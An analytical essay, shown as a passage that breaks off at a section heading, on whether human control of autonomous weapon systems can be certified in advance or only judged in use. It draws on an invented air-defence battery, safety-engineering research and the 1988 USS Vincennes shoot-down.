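# Can human control of a weapon system be certified, or only judged in use?

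## Human control, certification and context of use: what the terms mean

Some weapon systems can select and attack a target without a person choosing it. Such systems have defended ships, vehicles and bases for decades, because missiles and rockets can arrive faster than a crew can respond. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that at least 30 countries owned them. Diplomats at the United Nations call a weapon system a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

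Governments broadly agree that people must keep control of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on these weapons by consensus, its chair told the preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The experts affirmed in the report that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In November, the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

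Even with agreement on the principle, a ministry that buys such a weapon needs to know whether an authority can certify, before the weapon enters service, that people will control it, or whether this can only be judged in use. An authority issues a certificate once, but whatever crew is on duty has to exercise control in every engagement. If an authority can vouch for control in advance, parliaments and treaty partners have something to rely on before the weapon is used. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from operations, including some that went wrong.

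### An invented air-defence battery

An invented air-defence battery illustrates the terms. Its radar detects objects in the sky and follows them, and each object it is following is called a track. The battery fires at each track 12 seconds after the track appears on the screen, unless its only operator vetoes the shot. She needs 6 seconds to check a track and decide, and she checks tracks one at a time, in the order they appeared.

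A check is on time only if it ends before the battery fires, so it has to start within 6 seconds of the track's appearance. Suppose a new track appears when the operator is 4 seconds into another check. The new track waits 2 seconds, and its check ends 8 seconds after it appeared, 4 seconds before the battery would fire. If a track has to wait 7 seconds, the battery fires on it one second before the operator finishes checking it.

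The closest real systems are those Horowitz and Scharre call human-supervised autonomous defensive systems. People control such a system by setting the rules of engagement (orders stating when and against what a force may use its weapons), deciding to switch it on, and watching it so that they can switch it off. As in the invented battery, nobody presses a button to fire at each target.

### Having control and exercising it

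Human control means both people's ability to direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force and their exercise of that ability. In ordinary speech people don't distinguish the two, and much of the disagreement about certification comes from the same confusion.

Control as an ability requires information about the target and its surroundings, time to act on it, authority to decide, and the means to stop the weapon. Any of these can be missing when the others are present. An operator with a working stop button but a blank screen lacks information. An operator who can see the target but must first call a distant headquarters may lack authority, and will run out of time waiting for an answer.

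A person exercises control over a given attack by taking in the available information, forming a judgement and acting on it, perhaps by deliberately letting the weapon fire. A crew can be fully able to control the weapon and still fail to do so, because the operator is looking elsewhere or has fallen into the habit of letting every countdown run out. A good outcome doesn't show that anyone exercised control. If the invented battery shoots down a hostile missile that the operator never checked, it has performed well, but nobody controlled that shot.

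Whether control can be certified therefore depends on whether "control" means the ability to control a weapon or the exercise of that ability in an attack. An authority can collect evidence of the ability beforehand, such as how long a check takes, whether the veto reaches the launcher, and whether the screen displays what the operator needs. It can then certify the ability for the conditions in which that evidence holds. It cannot certify that a crew will exercise control in a future attack, and can at most forecast this from how crews behaved in trials.

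A defender of certification can fairly reply that such forecasts are useful and that people rely on them everywhere. How far to rely on this forecast depends on how closely the trials resembled the fighting.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase that dominates the debate, "meaningful human control", comes from *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on harm from weapons. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. A Ministry of Defence note on doctrine (a force's official teaching on how it fights and uses its weapons) was looser. According to the note, only a small technical step separated existing drones from an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, and such an attack could be entirely legal. To give the minister's promise some content, Article 36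 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named three requirements: adequate information for the operator and those who plan the attack, a positive action by a human operator to start it, and accountability for the outcome.

The invented battery appears to fail the requirement of positive action, since it fires when the operator does nothing. Its owners might answer that the attack began with a positive action, when an officer switched the battery on. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several target objects, but says control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target and its context. Whether the battery meets the requirement therefore depends on how much shooting counts as one attack, and the law gives no practical measure of that.

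Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, concede as much about the word "attack". They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatever, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts it, without understanding why, does not have control in any substantive sense. From there they work out what strengthens control over any technology:

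- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- People act in time and can intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

On the first item, they write that predictability, reliability and transparency help a user to understand a weapon but cannot by themselves ensure control, because control also depends on what the user is trying to achieve and where.

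Horowitz and Scharre defined the phrase by looking at how people use weapons today. They objected to a stricter definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, which required "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They point out that catapults and thrown rocks would fail that standard. Their own definition has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know of the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

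An authority can check that the design has been tested and the operators trained before anyone fields the weapon, by reading the trial reports, inspecting the interface and looking up who passed the course. It can also find out whether, in trials, the battery's screen lets an operator tell an airliner from a missile within 6 seconds. But whether an operator had sufficient information and made an informed decision about one track on one night depends on the circumstances of that use. Certifying all three components therefore requires two different kinds of assurance.

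Other writers have noticed the same inconsistency. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the law lecturer Masoud Zamani complains that Article 36 first used the phrase for something a government should ensure in each attack and then, a page later, as a test of which systems a government may develop. He also lists what states told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that control requires. Most of the entries are abilities that a force could have without ever using them: to limit targets and tasks, to restrict duration, area and scale, to change the mission, and to interrupt or deactivate the system.

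Not everyone accepts that the exercise of control has to happen at the moment of attack. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds human judgement in three stages of a weapon's life: design, operational planning and engagement. In the invented battery, the person who settled on 12 seconds and the planner who chose the battery's location both made decisions that affect every later shot. At the UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye said on record that it does not read the experts' text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. If earlier decisions count as exercise, an authority can examine much of it beforehand, because those decisions are already on paper.

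Roff and Moyes object to this on legal grounds. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, puts the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that orders from higher up cannot replace judgement about the attack itself. That inference is open to dispute, but a designer cannot supply such judgement. The engineer who chose 12 seconds knew nothing about any particular aircraft. It is safer to use "exercise" only for what people do about a given attack, and to say that design and planning give them the ability to exercise control.

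### The five parts of a certificate

As a working definition, certification is a formal statement by an authorised body, based on evidence gathered beforehand, that a defined object meets stated requirements under stated conditions. The definition has five parts: object, requirements, evidence, conditions and authority.

A ministry would do better to certify a configuration, meaning a defined combination of hardware, software version, interface, crew, training and procedures. If it certifies only the launcher, the radar and the software, it leaves out the operator, the only person who could exercise control. Certifying a configuration includes the operator, but only as someone who has completed certain training. It does not cover the particular person on duty or how tired that person is.

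A tester has no way to measure whether a system meets the requirement "The battery shall be under meaningful human control." The requirement "The operator finishes checking every track before the battery fires on it" can be tested with a stopwatch. But a measurable requirement like this covers less than people wanted, since an operator can finish every check on time and still misread what she saw.

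The evidence comes from trials, simulators and engineering analysis, all done before fielding and in surroundings that the testers arranged. The conditions on a certificate state how far that evidence applies. For the hypothetical battery, an authority could truthfully certify that every check will be on time provided that none has to wait more than 6 seconds to start. This follows from the arithmetic, but it is of little use until somebody finds out how often tracks arrive close together where the battery will be deployed. When a force writes such conditions down as limits on use (target types, area, duration, tempo), they form an operating envelope.

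Finally, the authority must have the right to refuse certification, and someone in it must be accountable for the statement, so a manufacturer's brochure with the same wording and test data would not be a certificate.

Several other official acts resemble certification and often happen around the same time.

| Act | What it concerns | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A system or a part of it, in a trial | What happened when the testers did this? |
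| Legal review | A new weapon | Would its use be unlawful in some or all circumstances? |
| Operator qualification | A person | Has this person reached the standard for the job? |
| Permission for a mission | One use, at a known time and place | May this unit use the weapon here, against these targets? |
| Certification | A configuration | Does it meet the stated requirements under the stated conditions? |

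People who buy weapons already distinguish between some of these terms. In a notice published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) for a March 2026 side event, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance processes.

Zamani observes that training bears on the operator's competence, not on how much control the system allows her. A fully qualified operator of the invented battery still cannot check a track that has waited 7 seconds. A favourable legal review may not establish human control either. Trabucco argues that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, so a weapon that passes its review may be subject to no further legal duty of control. If she is right, a state could hold a sound legal review for a weapon that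 nobody can stop. The experts' report of September 2026, by contrast, ties compliance with the law to control and judgement.

Permission for a mission differs from other approvals because the officer who gives it knows the place, the date and something about the enemy. Giving it is itself an exercise of control, and the authority that certified the battery years earlier cannot do so in advance.

### Context of use

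That officer knows the context of use, which the certifying authority could only assume. Context of use means the crew, doctrine, rules of engagement, tempo, adversary and surroundings in which a force uses a weapon. Tempo is how fast events that need a decision arrive, which for the invented battery is the number of tracks per minute.

Any of these can change what a 6-second check achieves, even if the battery stays the same. If the rules of engagement require the operator to veto any track she cannot identify, an inconclusive check ends in a veto, and an attacker may get through. If they require her to veto only tracks she recognises as friendly or civilian, the same check ends in a launch. An adversary who sends decoys in bunches can fill the queue so that later tracks wait too long. A battery beside a busy air corridor has to distinguish airliners from threats, which a battery in an empty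 desert rarely has to do.

Roff and Moyes conclude from this variation that designers should supply guidance and constraints on the contexts in which people may use a weapon, because a commander's ability to predict what it will do generally shrinks as the environment becomes more complex, the area wider and the period of use longer. Those who doubt certification go further and doubt that any list of constraints written beforehand can capture control. They regard control as an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which no part has alone.

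## The argument that control exists only in use

Writers who regard control as an emergent property draw on safety engineering, on research into how people work with machines, and on studies of how armed forces choose their targets. Put together, these give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Control is a relation between people, a machine and a situation.
2. That relation changes with the crew, the doctrine, the rules of engagement and the tempo.
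3. After testing, these conditions vary in ways that testers cannot list in full.
4. A test samples only some of the possible combinations.
5. Therefore no test of the system guarantees that people will control it in use.

Even if all four premises are true, they may not show that certification fails. A tester who understands how control varies with conditions can predict it for conditions she never tried, just as an engineer can calculate what a bridge will carry without testing every load. How far the argument applies depends on whether control varies in ways that nobody can predict.

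### Control as a relation

In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two researchers on work and technology, objected to engineers' practice of listing what people and machines each did well and dividing tasks accordingly. They proposed studying the person and the machine as one unit, a joint cognitive system, which pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour based on experience. On this view, examining the invented battery's operator and software separately cannot show whether she has control. She can recognise an airliner and the software can count down from 12, but she can prevent a wrongful shot only if the countdown leaves her enough time.

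Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety in the same way in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012). She writes that an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but a statement about its safety is meaningless without a description of the plant around it. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall would be unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable.

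She also lists four conditions that a controller must meet: a goal, a means of affecting the process, a way of observing its state, and a model of how it behaves. In the invented battery, the rules of engagement supply the goal, the veto is the means, and the screen shows the state. The model is the operator's understanding of what the battery will do next, and inspecting the launcher cannot show whether that understanding is correct. Leveson's example of a wrong model is the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He commanded a working ship but left the mooring wrongly believing that the car-deck doors were shut.

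Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who interviewed or talked with more than fifty military practitioners, includes many more people in the relation. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she follows an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, recommended weapons and aim points, and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to where the GPS-guided bombs can reach the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch, typically without having seen the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis.

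One can argue either way about whether this pilot has meaningful control. Ekelhof thinks it may be the wrong question, and would rather ask how the military organisation ensures control over its critical decisions. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes the six phases of NATO's targeting process, in which staff set objectives, select targets, match weapons to them, plan the mission, carry it out and assess the result. One person's early decisions limit what others can decide later.

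This work makes a good case that control is a relation between people, machine and situation, but it does not follow that control exists only in use or that nobody can examine it beforehand. The fit between a key and a lock is also a relation, and a locksmith can test it in the shop. Similarly, an exercise brings people, machine and situation together, and an observer can watch an operator stop the weapon. If control is a relation, though, nobody can certify it by examining the launcher alone.

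Ekelhof's account also helps the defenders of certification, because many of the decisions she describes are written down before anyone takes off. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that a state could in many situations lawfully use weapons that target without direct human input, if it followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapon under the conditions of the moment. That last requirement depends on the situation in which the weapon is used. As Ekelhof points out, applying NATO's doctrine takes judgement, according to the doctrine itself, so correct written procedures don't show how well a staff will apply them.

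### How control changes while the machine stays the same

The invented battery shows how much tempo alone can do. Suppose that tracks appear at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, which statisticians call Poisson arrivals. Every check takes exactly 6 seconds, and the operator checks even tracks on which the battery has already fired. Let r be the tempo multiplied by the checking time, which is the share of her time that checking takes up. At 1 track a minute, r is 6/60, or 0.1. In the long run, the share of tracks that she checks too late is

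1 − (1 − r)e^r

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The formula follows from the number of tracks the operator has on hand when a new one appears. If she has at most one, the new track gets its check in time, because it waits no longer than the rest of one check. If she has two or more, it waits more than 6 seconds. She is idle for a share 1 − r of the time, so the same share of new tracks appear when she has none on hand. In a steady queue of this kind, the same share of checks also end with none on hand. This happens when she had at most one track on hand at the end of the previous check and no new track appeared during the 6 seconds of the latest one. The probability that no new track appears in that time is e^(−r). So 1 − r equals the share of checks that end with at most one track on hand, multiplied by e^(−r). That share is therefore (1 − r)e^r, which is also the share of tracks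 checked in time.

| Tempo (tracks a minute) | r | Late, if she checks every track | Missed, if she skips tracks she cannot check in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 27.1% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 55.5% | 20.0% |

At 1 track a minute, the operator misses the deadline about once in 200 tracks. At 8 a minute, she misses it more than half the time, even though her skill and the radar, software, screen and launcher are the same. At 10 a minute, she falls further behind for as long as the attack lasts.

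The last column shows the effect of changing only the doctrine. Suppose the operator's instructions tell her to skip any track that she can no longer check in time, and that skipping takes no time. The share of tracks that get no timely check is then 1 − 1/(r + e^(−r)), and at 8 tracks a minute it falls from 55.5% to 20%. Under the old instructions, she spent 6 seconds on each track that she could no longer check in time, while the time to check others was running out.

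A different operator changes the figures again. If a tired operator needed 8 seconds for each check, a track could wait only 4 seconds before its check had to start, and the share checked in time would be (1 − s)e^(s/2), where s is the tempo multiplied by 8 seconds. At 1 track a minute, 7.4% of tracks would be late instead of 0.5%. At 4 a minute, 39% would be late instead of 10.5%. The same two-second slowdown would make many more tracks late when the operator is busy. In practice, calling control an emergent property means that nobody can state the effect of the crew without also stating the tempo.

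Real crews also change how they work when conditions change. Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control: strategic, in which people plan well ahead; tactical; opportunistic, in which they act on whatever stands out at the moment; and scrambled, in which their next action is close to random. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton and colleagues had teams run a simulated energy distribution system. The researchers could reliably assign the teams' behaviour to the four modes, and the teams moved between modes in the order Hollnagel had predicted. Running a simulated energy network is very different from responding to an air raid, but the experiment supports the view that control depends on context and suggests that this dependence follows a pattern.

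War also changes a crew's goals. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise earlier researchers for observing aircraft carriers only in peacetime, when a crew's main goal is to launch and land aircraft safely and flights can wait for better weather. In wartime, the crew must also serve the wider operation's plans and demands for speed, and safety may no longer come first. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war. They rely on two cases, the grounding of the USS *Enterprise* and the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner, so their evidence that combat degrades a crew's performance is suggestive at best.

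The second premise is the easiest of the four to accept. But control can depend heavily on context and still be predictable for anyone who knows the context. The figures for the invented battery, for example, came from a formula, not from combat.

### What testers cannot list

To know the context, a tester has to foresee how people will work. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, calls people's assumptions about how a job should be done "work-as-imagined" and what they actually do "work-as-done". He holds that nobody can prescribe work exactly, even in principle, because every prescription assumes an imagined world in which the work will take place. The gap is easy to close when people plan their own work, since they notice a mismatch and adjust. It is much harder to close when people write procedures for others, in another place and at an earlier time, often with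 outdated information, as those who write a test plan for a weapon do.

The studies that Dulac and colleagues review support this. Operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and their departures usually make sense given their workload and the time they have. In the invented battery, an operator who has spent three weeks confirming that every track from the west is the scheduled cargo flight may start checking those tracks in two seconds. This frees time for other tracks but also creates an opening for an attacker. The habit would not appear in any trial report because it developed after the trial.

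Conditions that everybody counted on can fail too. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe practices that army commanders use to keep control today, including briefings in which subordinates restate their orders, training exercises, and rules of engagement that military lawyers review. In the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, a rapid advance and scattered fighting broke down communication between units. The units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an A-10 attack aircraft hit a Marine unit by mistake.

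A ministry might respond by drilling operators until they never deviate, but that could make matters worse. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more its human operator's contribution matters, because the operator has to recognise when the automation is going wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats people's variability as an asset without which few of the usual remedies for human error would work. If so, an operator who does only what the test plan foresaw is little help in the situations it left out, which are a large part of the reason for having an operator. *The Human in Control* accepts that a description of what people should do may be a reasonable standard for a system that engineers can specify completely, but says most systems that combine people and technology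 cannot be specified that way.

An adversary makes the problem worse. Suppose only five tracks appear near the invented battery in an hour. If they arrive at random, the formula gives a late share far below 0.1%. If an attacker launches all five at once, the operator can check at most two in time, and the battery fires on at least three that she hasn't finished checking. The average tempo is the same in both cases, but the attacker has broken the assumption that arrivals are independent, and any competent attacker has a motive to look for assumptions like that.

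The third premise is therefore true, but less follows from it than one might expect. Hollnagel himself thinks people can manage work that they cannot prescribe, by finding out what shapes it and then keeping its variability "within acceptable limits". Leveson allows that organisations tend to drift towards greater risk, as people in different places each save a little time or money without seeing what the others have done. But she says the drift is predictable, and that designers can prevent it or operators can detect it from early signs. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder doesn't need to list every way a ship might sink before fitting it with lifeboats.

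### Why sampling is harder than it looks

The fourth premise rests largely on arithmetic. If each of the six parts of a context of use, from crew to surroundings, could take only ten forms, there would be a million combinations, and no trial programme covers more than a small fraction of them.

But testing by sample is ordinary practice, and pollsters don't interview every voter. Whether a sample supports conclusions about the untested cases depends partly on its size and partly on the kind of system. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* takes three kinds from systems theory. Some systems have parts that engineers can analyse separately. Others, like the molecules of a gas, are so irregular that averages describe them well. A third group has too many interactions for complete analysis and too much structure for averages to be reliable. Leveson puts complex software and social systems in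 this third group, and a weapon with its crew and its enemy surely belongs there too.

This is a better reason to doubt tests than the number of combinations. A trial that spreads the invented battery's tracks evenly over many hours could produce an excellent average without showing what happens in the one minute when five arrive together. A random sample of calm and busy hours is also a poor guide to how the battery would perform against an enemy who chooses when to attack.

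Trials that vary only the radar picture and the operator's reactions would also miss much of what determines whether civilians die. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that control over the trigger pull alone will not protect civilians adequately, and it called for a safety net combining targeting practice, policy and testing. Ekelhof cites earlier research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training. Testers can widen the trials to include planning staff and commanders, but they would then have even more combinations to cover.

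Testers can still choose the hard cases on purpose. Someone who understands why the invented battery's operator falls behind will test bunched arrivals first, and will learn more from ten such trials than from a thousand quiet hours. The premise is true, but how much it weakens the case for certification depends on how well testers understand why operators lose control.

### Whether designers can build control in

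The argument takes the idea that safety is emergent from Leveson's work, but her own conclusion from that idea is nearly the opposite. She holds that emergent properties come from constraints on how the parts of a system interact, and that engineers can impose such constraints. For example, a ferry's doors must be shut before it leaves port, and a lander's engines must keep running until it reaches the ground.

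The invented battery could have a constraint of this kind if its designers reversed the default, so that it fired on a track only after the operator had finished checking it and approved the shot. Provided that the launch circuit worked, the battery could not then fire on an unchecked track, no matter how fast tracks arrived, how tired the crew was or how cunning the enemy was. An engineer could establish this by examining the circuit, without listing the ways in which tracks might bunch. But at 8 tracks a minute, the operator would decide on more than half of them after the 12 seconds had passed, and some of those could be missiles. How to weigh the lives of the people the battery defends against those of airline passengers is a political and moral question, and Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers can inform such choices but cannot settle them.

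Such a constraint secures only partial control, since an operator who approves eight tracks a minute without reading the screen still satisfies it. Designers can guarantee part of the ability to control the weapon, but whether that ability is used depends on the operator.

Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about how much safety can depend on design. Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that Hollnagel's picture of her field bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The blog post *safe by design* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) explains that, in Leveson's view, an accident means the design failed to control some hazard, and relying on operators to adapt is dangerous. It contrasts this with the view of Hollnagel's colleagues in resilience engineering, who hold that every design is incomplete, so people have to fill the gaps and usually do so successfully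 and unnoticed.

Anyone who takes the first premise from Leveson and the third from Hollnagel therefore has to say who is right about design. For the invented battery, each is right about a different kind of case. When a track has waited 7 seconds, the operator doesn't have the time she needs, however resourceful she is, and only a change to the design or the instructions will help. But she has to use her judgement when an unfamiliar aircraft appears with a broken transponder, because the designers never thought of that case.

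Several philosophers also treat control as something people can design. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

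With its original settings, the invented battery fails the tracking condition whenever a check is late. There is a strong reason not to shoot down an airliner, yet the battery fires, even though the veto button works and an operator is sitting at it. Reversing the default brings the battery closer to meeting the condition. The tracing condition is about particular people, so an authority could largely check it in advance. It could ask who chose the 12 seconds, whether that person knew how quickly checks would start running late as the tempo rose, and whether the commander who switches the battery on knows this too.

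Steven Umbrello combines their account with Ekelhof's. He distinguishes an operational level, where staff plan and limit an attack, from a design level, where engineers make the weapon responsive to the reasons of the people who use it. Neither level is enough by itself, because planning achieves little if the weapon doesn't respond to the plan, and engineers can't build in responsiveness without knowing what planners need. He thinks that if both levels are in order, a highly autonomous weapon may be under better control than a less autonomous one. He concedes that the approach is weaker for ground systems that meet changing situations within the area planned for them. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania takes a similarly broad view, in which human control is the whole set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

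These accounts give designers something to aim at and an authority something to inspect, but they don't solve the problem of unforeseen conditions. No engineer can show that a weapon will respond properly to the relevant reasons in situations nobody has thought of. If control is a property of a wider system, it also depends on more people and procedures, which can change after the authority has certified the weapon.

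### The strong conclusion and the weak one

The argument is right that no test guarantees control in use, but tests give no guarantee for anything else that people certify either. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved potential problems among just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, either alone or if a backup also failed. They write that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if engineers had to resolve every uncertainty before using them. NASA lost two Shuttles, so its record doesn't justify carelessness, but a demand for guarantees would rule out nearly all complex technology. Army commanders' control over operations today doesn't meet that standard either. Madison and colleagues describe it as "acceptable, albeit not absolute".

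A defender of the argument can reply that certificates work in civil aviation because someone maintains the conditions. Dulac and colleagues explain that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A battery commander can't do this, because the enemy decides how many missiles to launch and how close together. This is a strong reply, and it affects how far anyone can rely on a certificate's conditions, but it doesn't show that the certificate is meaningless.

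The strong conclusion is that certifying human control is meaningless, because no control exists until a particular crew uses the weapon in a particular fight. This follows from the premises only if we can infer nothing about some conditions from results obtained under others, and the invented battery is a counterexample. Its late share rises with tempo in a way that anyone can calculate, and a reversed default would prevent unchecked shots at every tempo. Leveson, Hollnagel and Ekelhof, whose work supplies the premises, don't draw the strong conclusion. Leveson wants engineers to enforce constraints, Hollnagel wants managers to limit variability, and Ekelhof wants governments to examine the whole targeting process.

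The premises do support the weak conclusion that any certificate of human control is conditional. Such a certificate can cover only the ability to control the weapon under stated conditions, and its value depends on whether anyone in the field can tell when those conditions no longer hold. If the certificate for the invented battery assumes that tracks arrive independently and that the operator takes 6 seconds per check, and nobody on site is watching for bunched tracks or slower checks, those conditions can stop holding during an attack without the crew knowing.

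## Four shoot-downs by crewed air-defence systems

In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. An Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in 2024. Investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost minute by minute.

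Part of each crew's job was to prevent such mistakes. If a machine failed, better tests might have exposed the fault, and if a crew failed, better training might have helped. But if machine and crew each did roughly what their makers and trainers expected and together still shot at the wrong aircraft, the case supports the view that control is an emergent property.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

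On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers, displays and missile control, records what it detects. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could therefore compare the recordings with the crew's reports. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains both.

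| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, from 900 feet to 12,950 at launch | Descending, and at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Identification code | One that both civil and military aircraft use | One that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside its air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from the centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

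The radar and computers tracked the flight correctly. Fogarty thought the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on their data. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that they blamed the crew. But the equipment made some of the crew's mistakes easy to make, so blaming only the crew is too simple.

The mistaken identification began with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a coded query and a device on the aircraft answers. A supervisor on the *Vincennes* selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the panel that showed him IFF replies did not follow it. The panel kept showing replies from the original distance until he changed the setting by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. He attributed a reply to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. The weather that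 day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty's team concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own read-out would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty's team also thought he might have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but passed the report on without looking. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

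Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, far longer than the 12 seconds available in the invented battery. But he was also directing a gun battle. One gun had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was less than 15 away.

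The *Vincennes* already had the safeguard that a reversed default would give the invented battery. No missile could launch until several people had acted. Rogers had to turn a key, and other operators had to complete a sequence of steps. One officer kept pressing the wrong button, and his console kept prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, but the system did not assign one until the officer had finished his steps. The interlocks worked as intended and kept the decision to fire with people, but they could not ensure that the crew knew what they were firing at.

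The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two men aboard judged it to be an airliner, others saw it climbing, and the captain decided it was no threat. This is the closest the four cases come to an experiment, but the comparison is not a fair one because the airliner was flying towards the *Vincennes*, not the *Sides*, and the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats. On the *Vincennes*, too, an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

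Before the ship sailed, the Navy had given it the highest ratings for training and readiness, and Rogers had certified all his officers as qualified for their posts. Crews had rehearsed the rules of engagement in three exercises. These ratings are probably the closest that any of the four cases came to certifying a configuration, and they did not prevent the shoot-down. Rogers then changed the configuration by moving much of the responsibility for the air picture to a trusted senior officer and leaving a less experienced one at the post that normally coordinated air defence. This removed a check on the reports Rogers received. The crew practised the new arrangement in exercises in May. Crist thought Rogers could not have foreseen the weakness from those drills, and the ship had never been in combat before.

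Senior commanders disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was assumed to be hostile, coming from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Standing instructions required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction to that wording. If Crowe was right, a calmer crew with a better IFF panel might also have fired. The fault would then lie largely in the instructions and in the decision to fight beneath a civil air route, neither of which a test of Aegis could have revealed.

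### Two aircraft and nine missiles in Iraq

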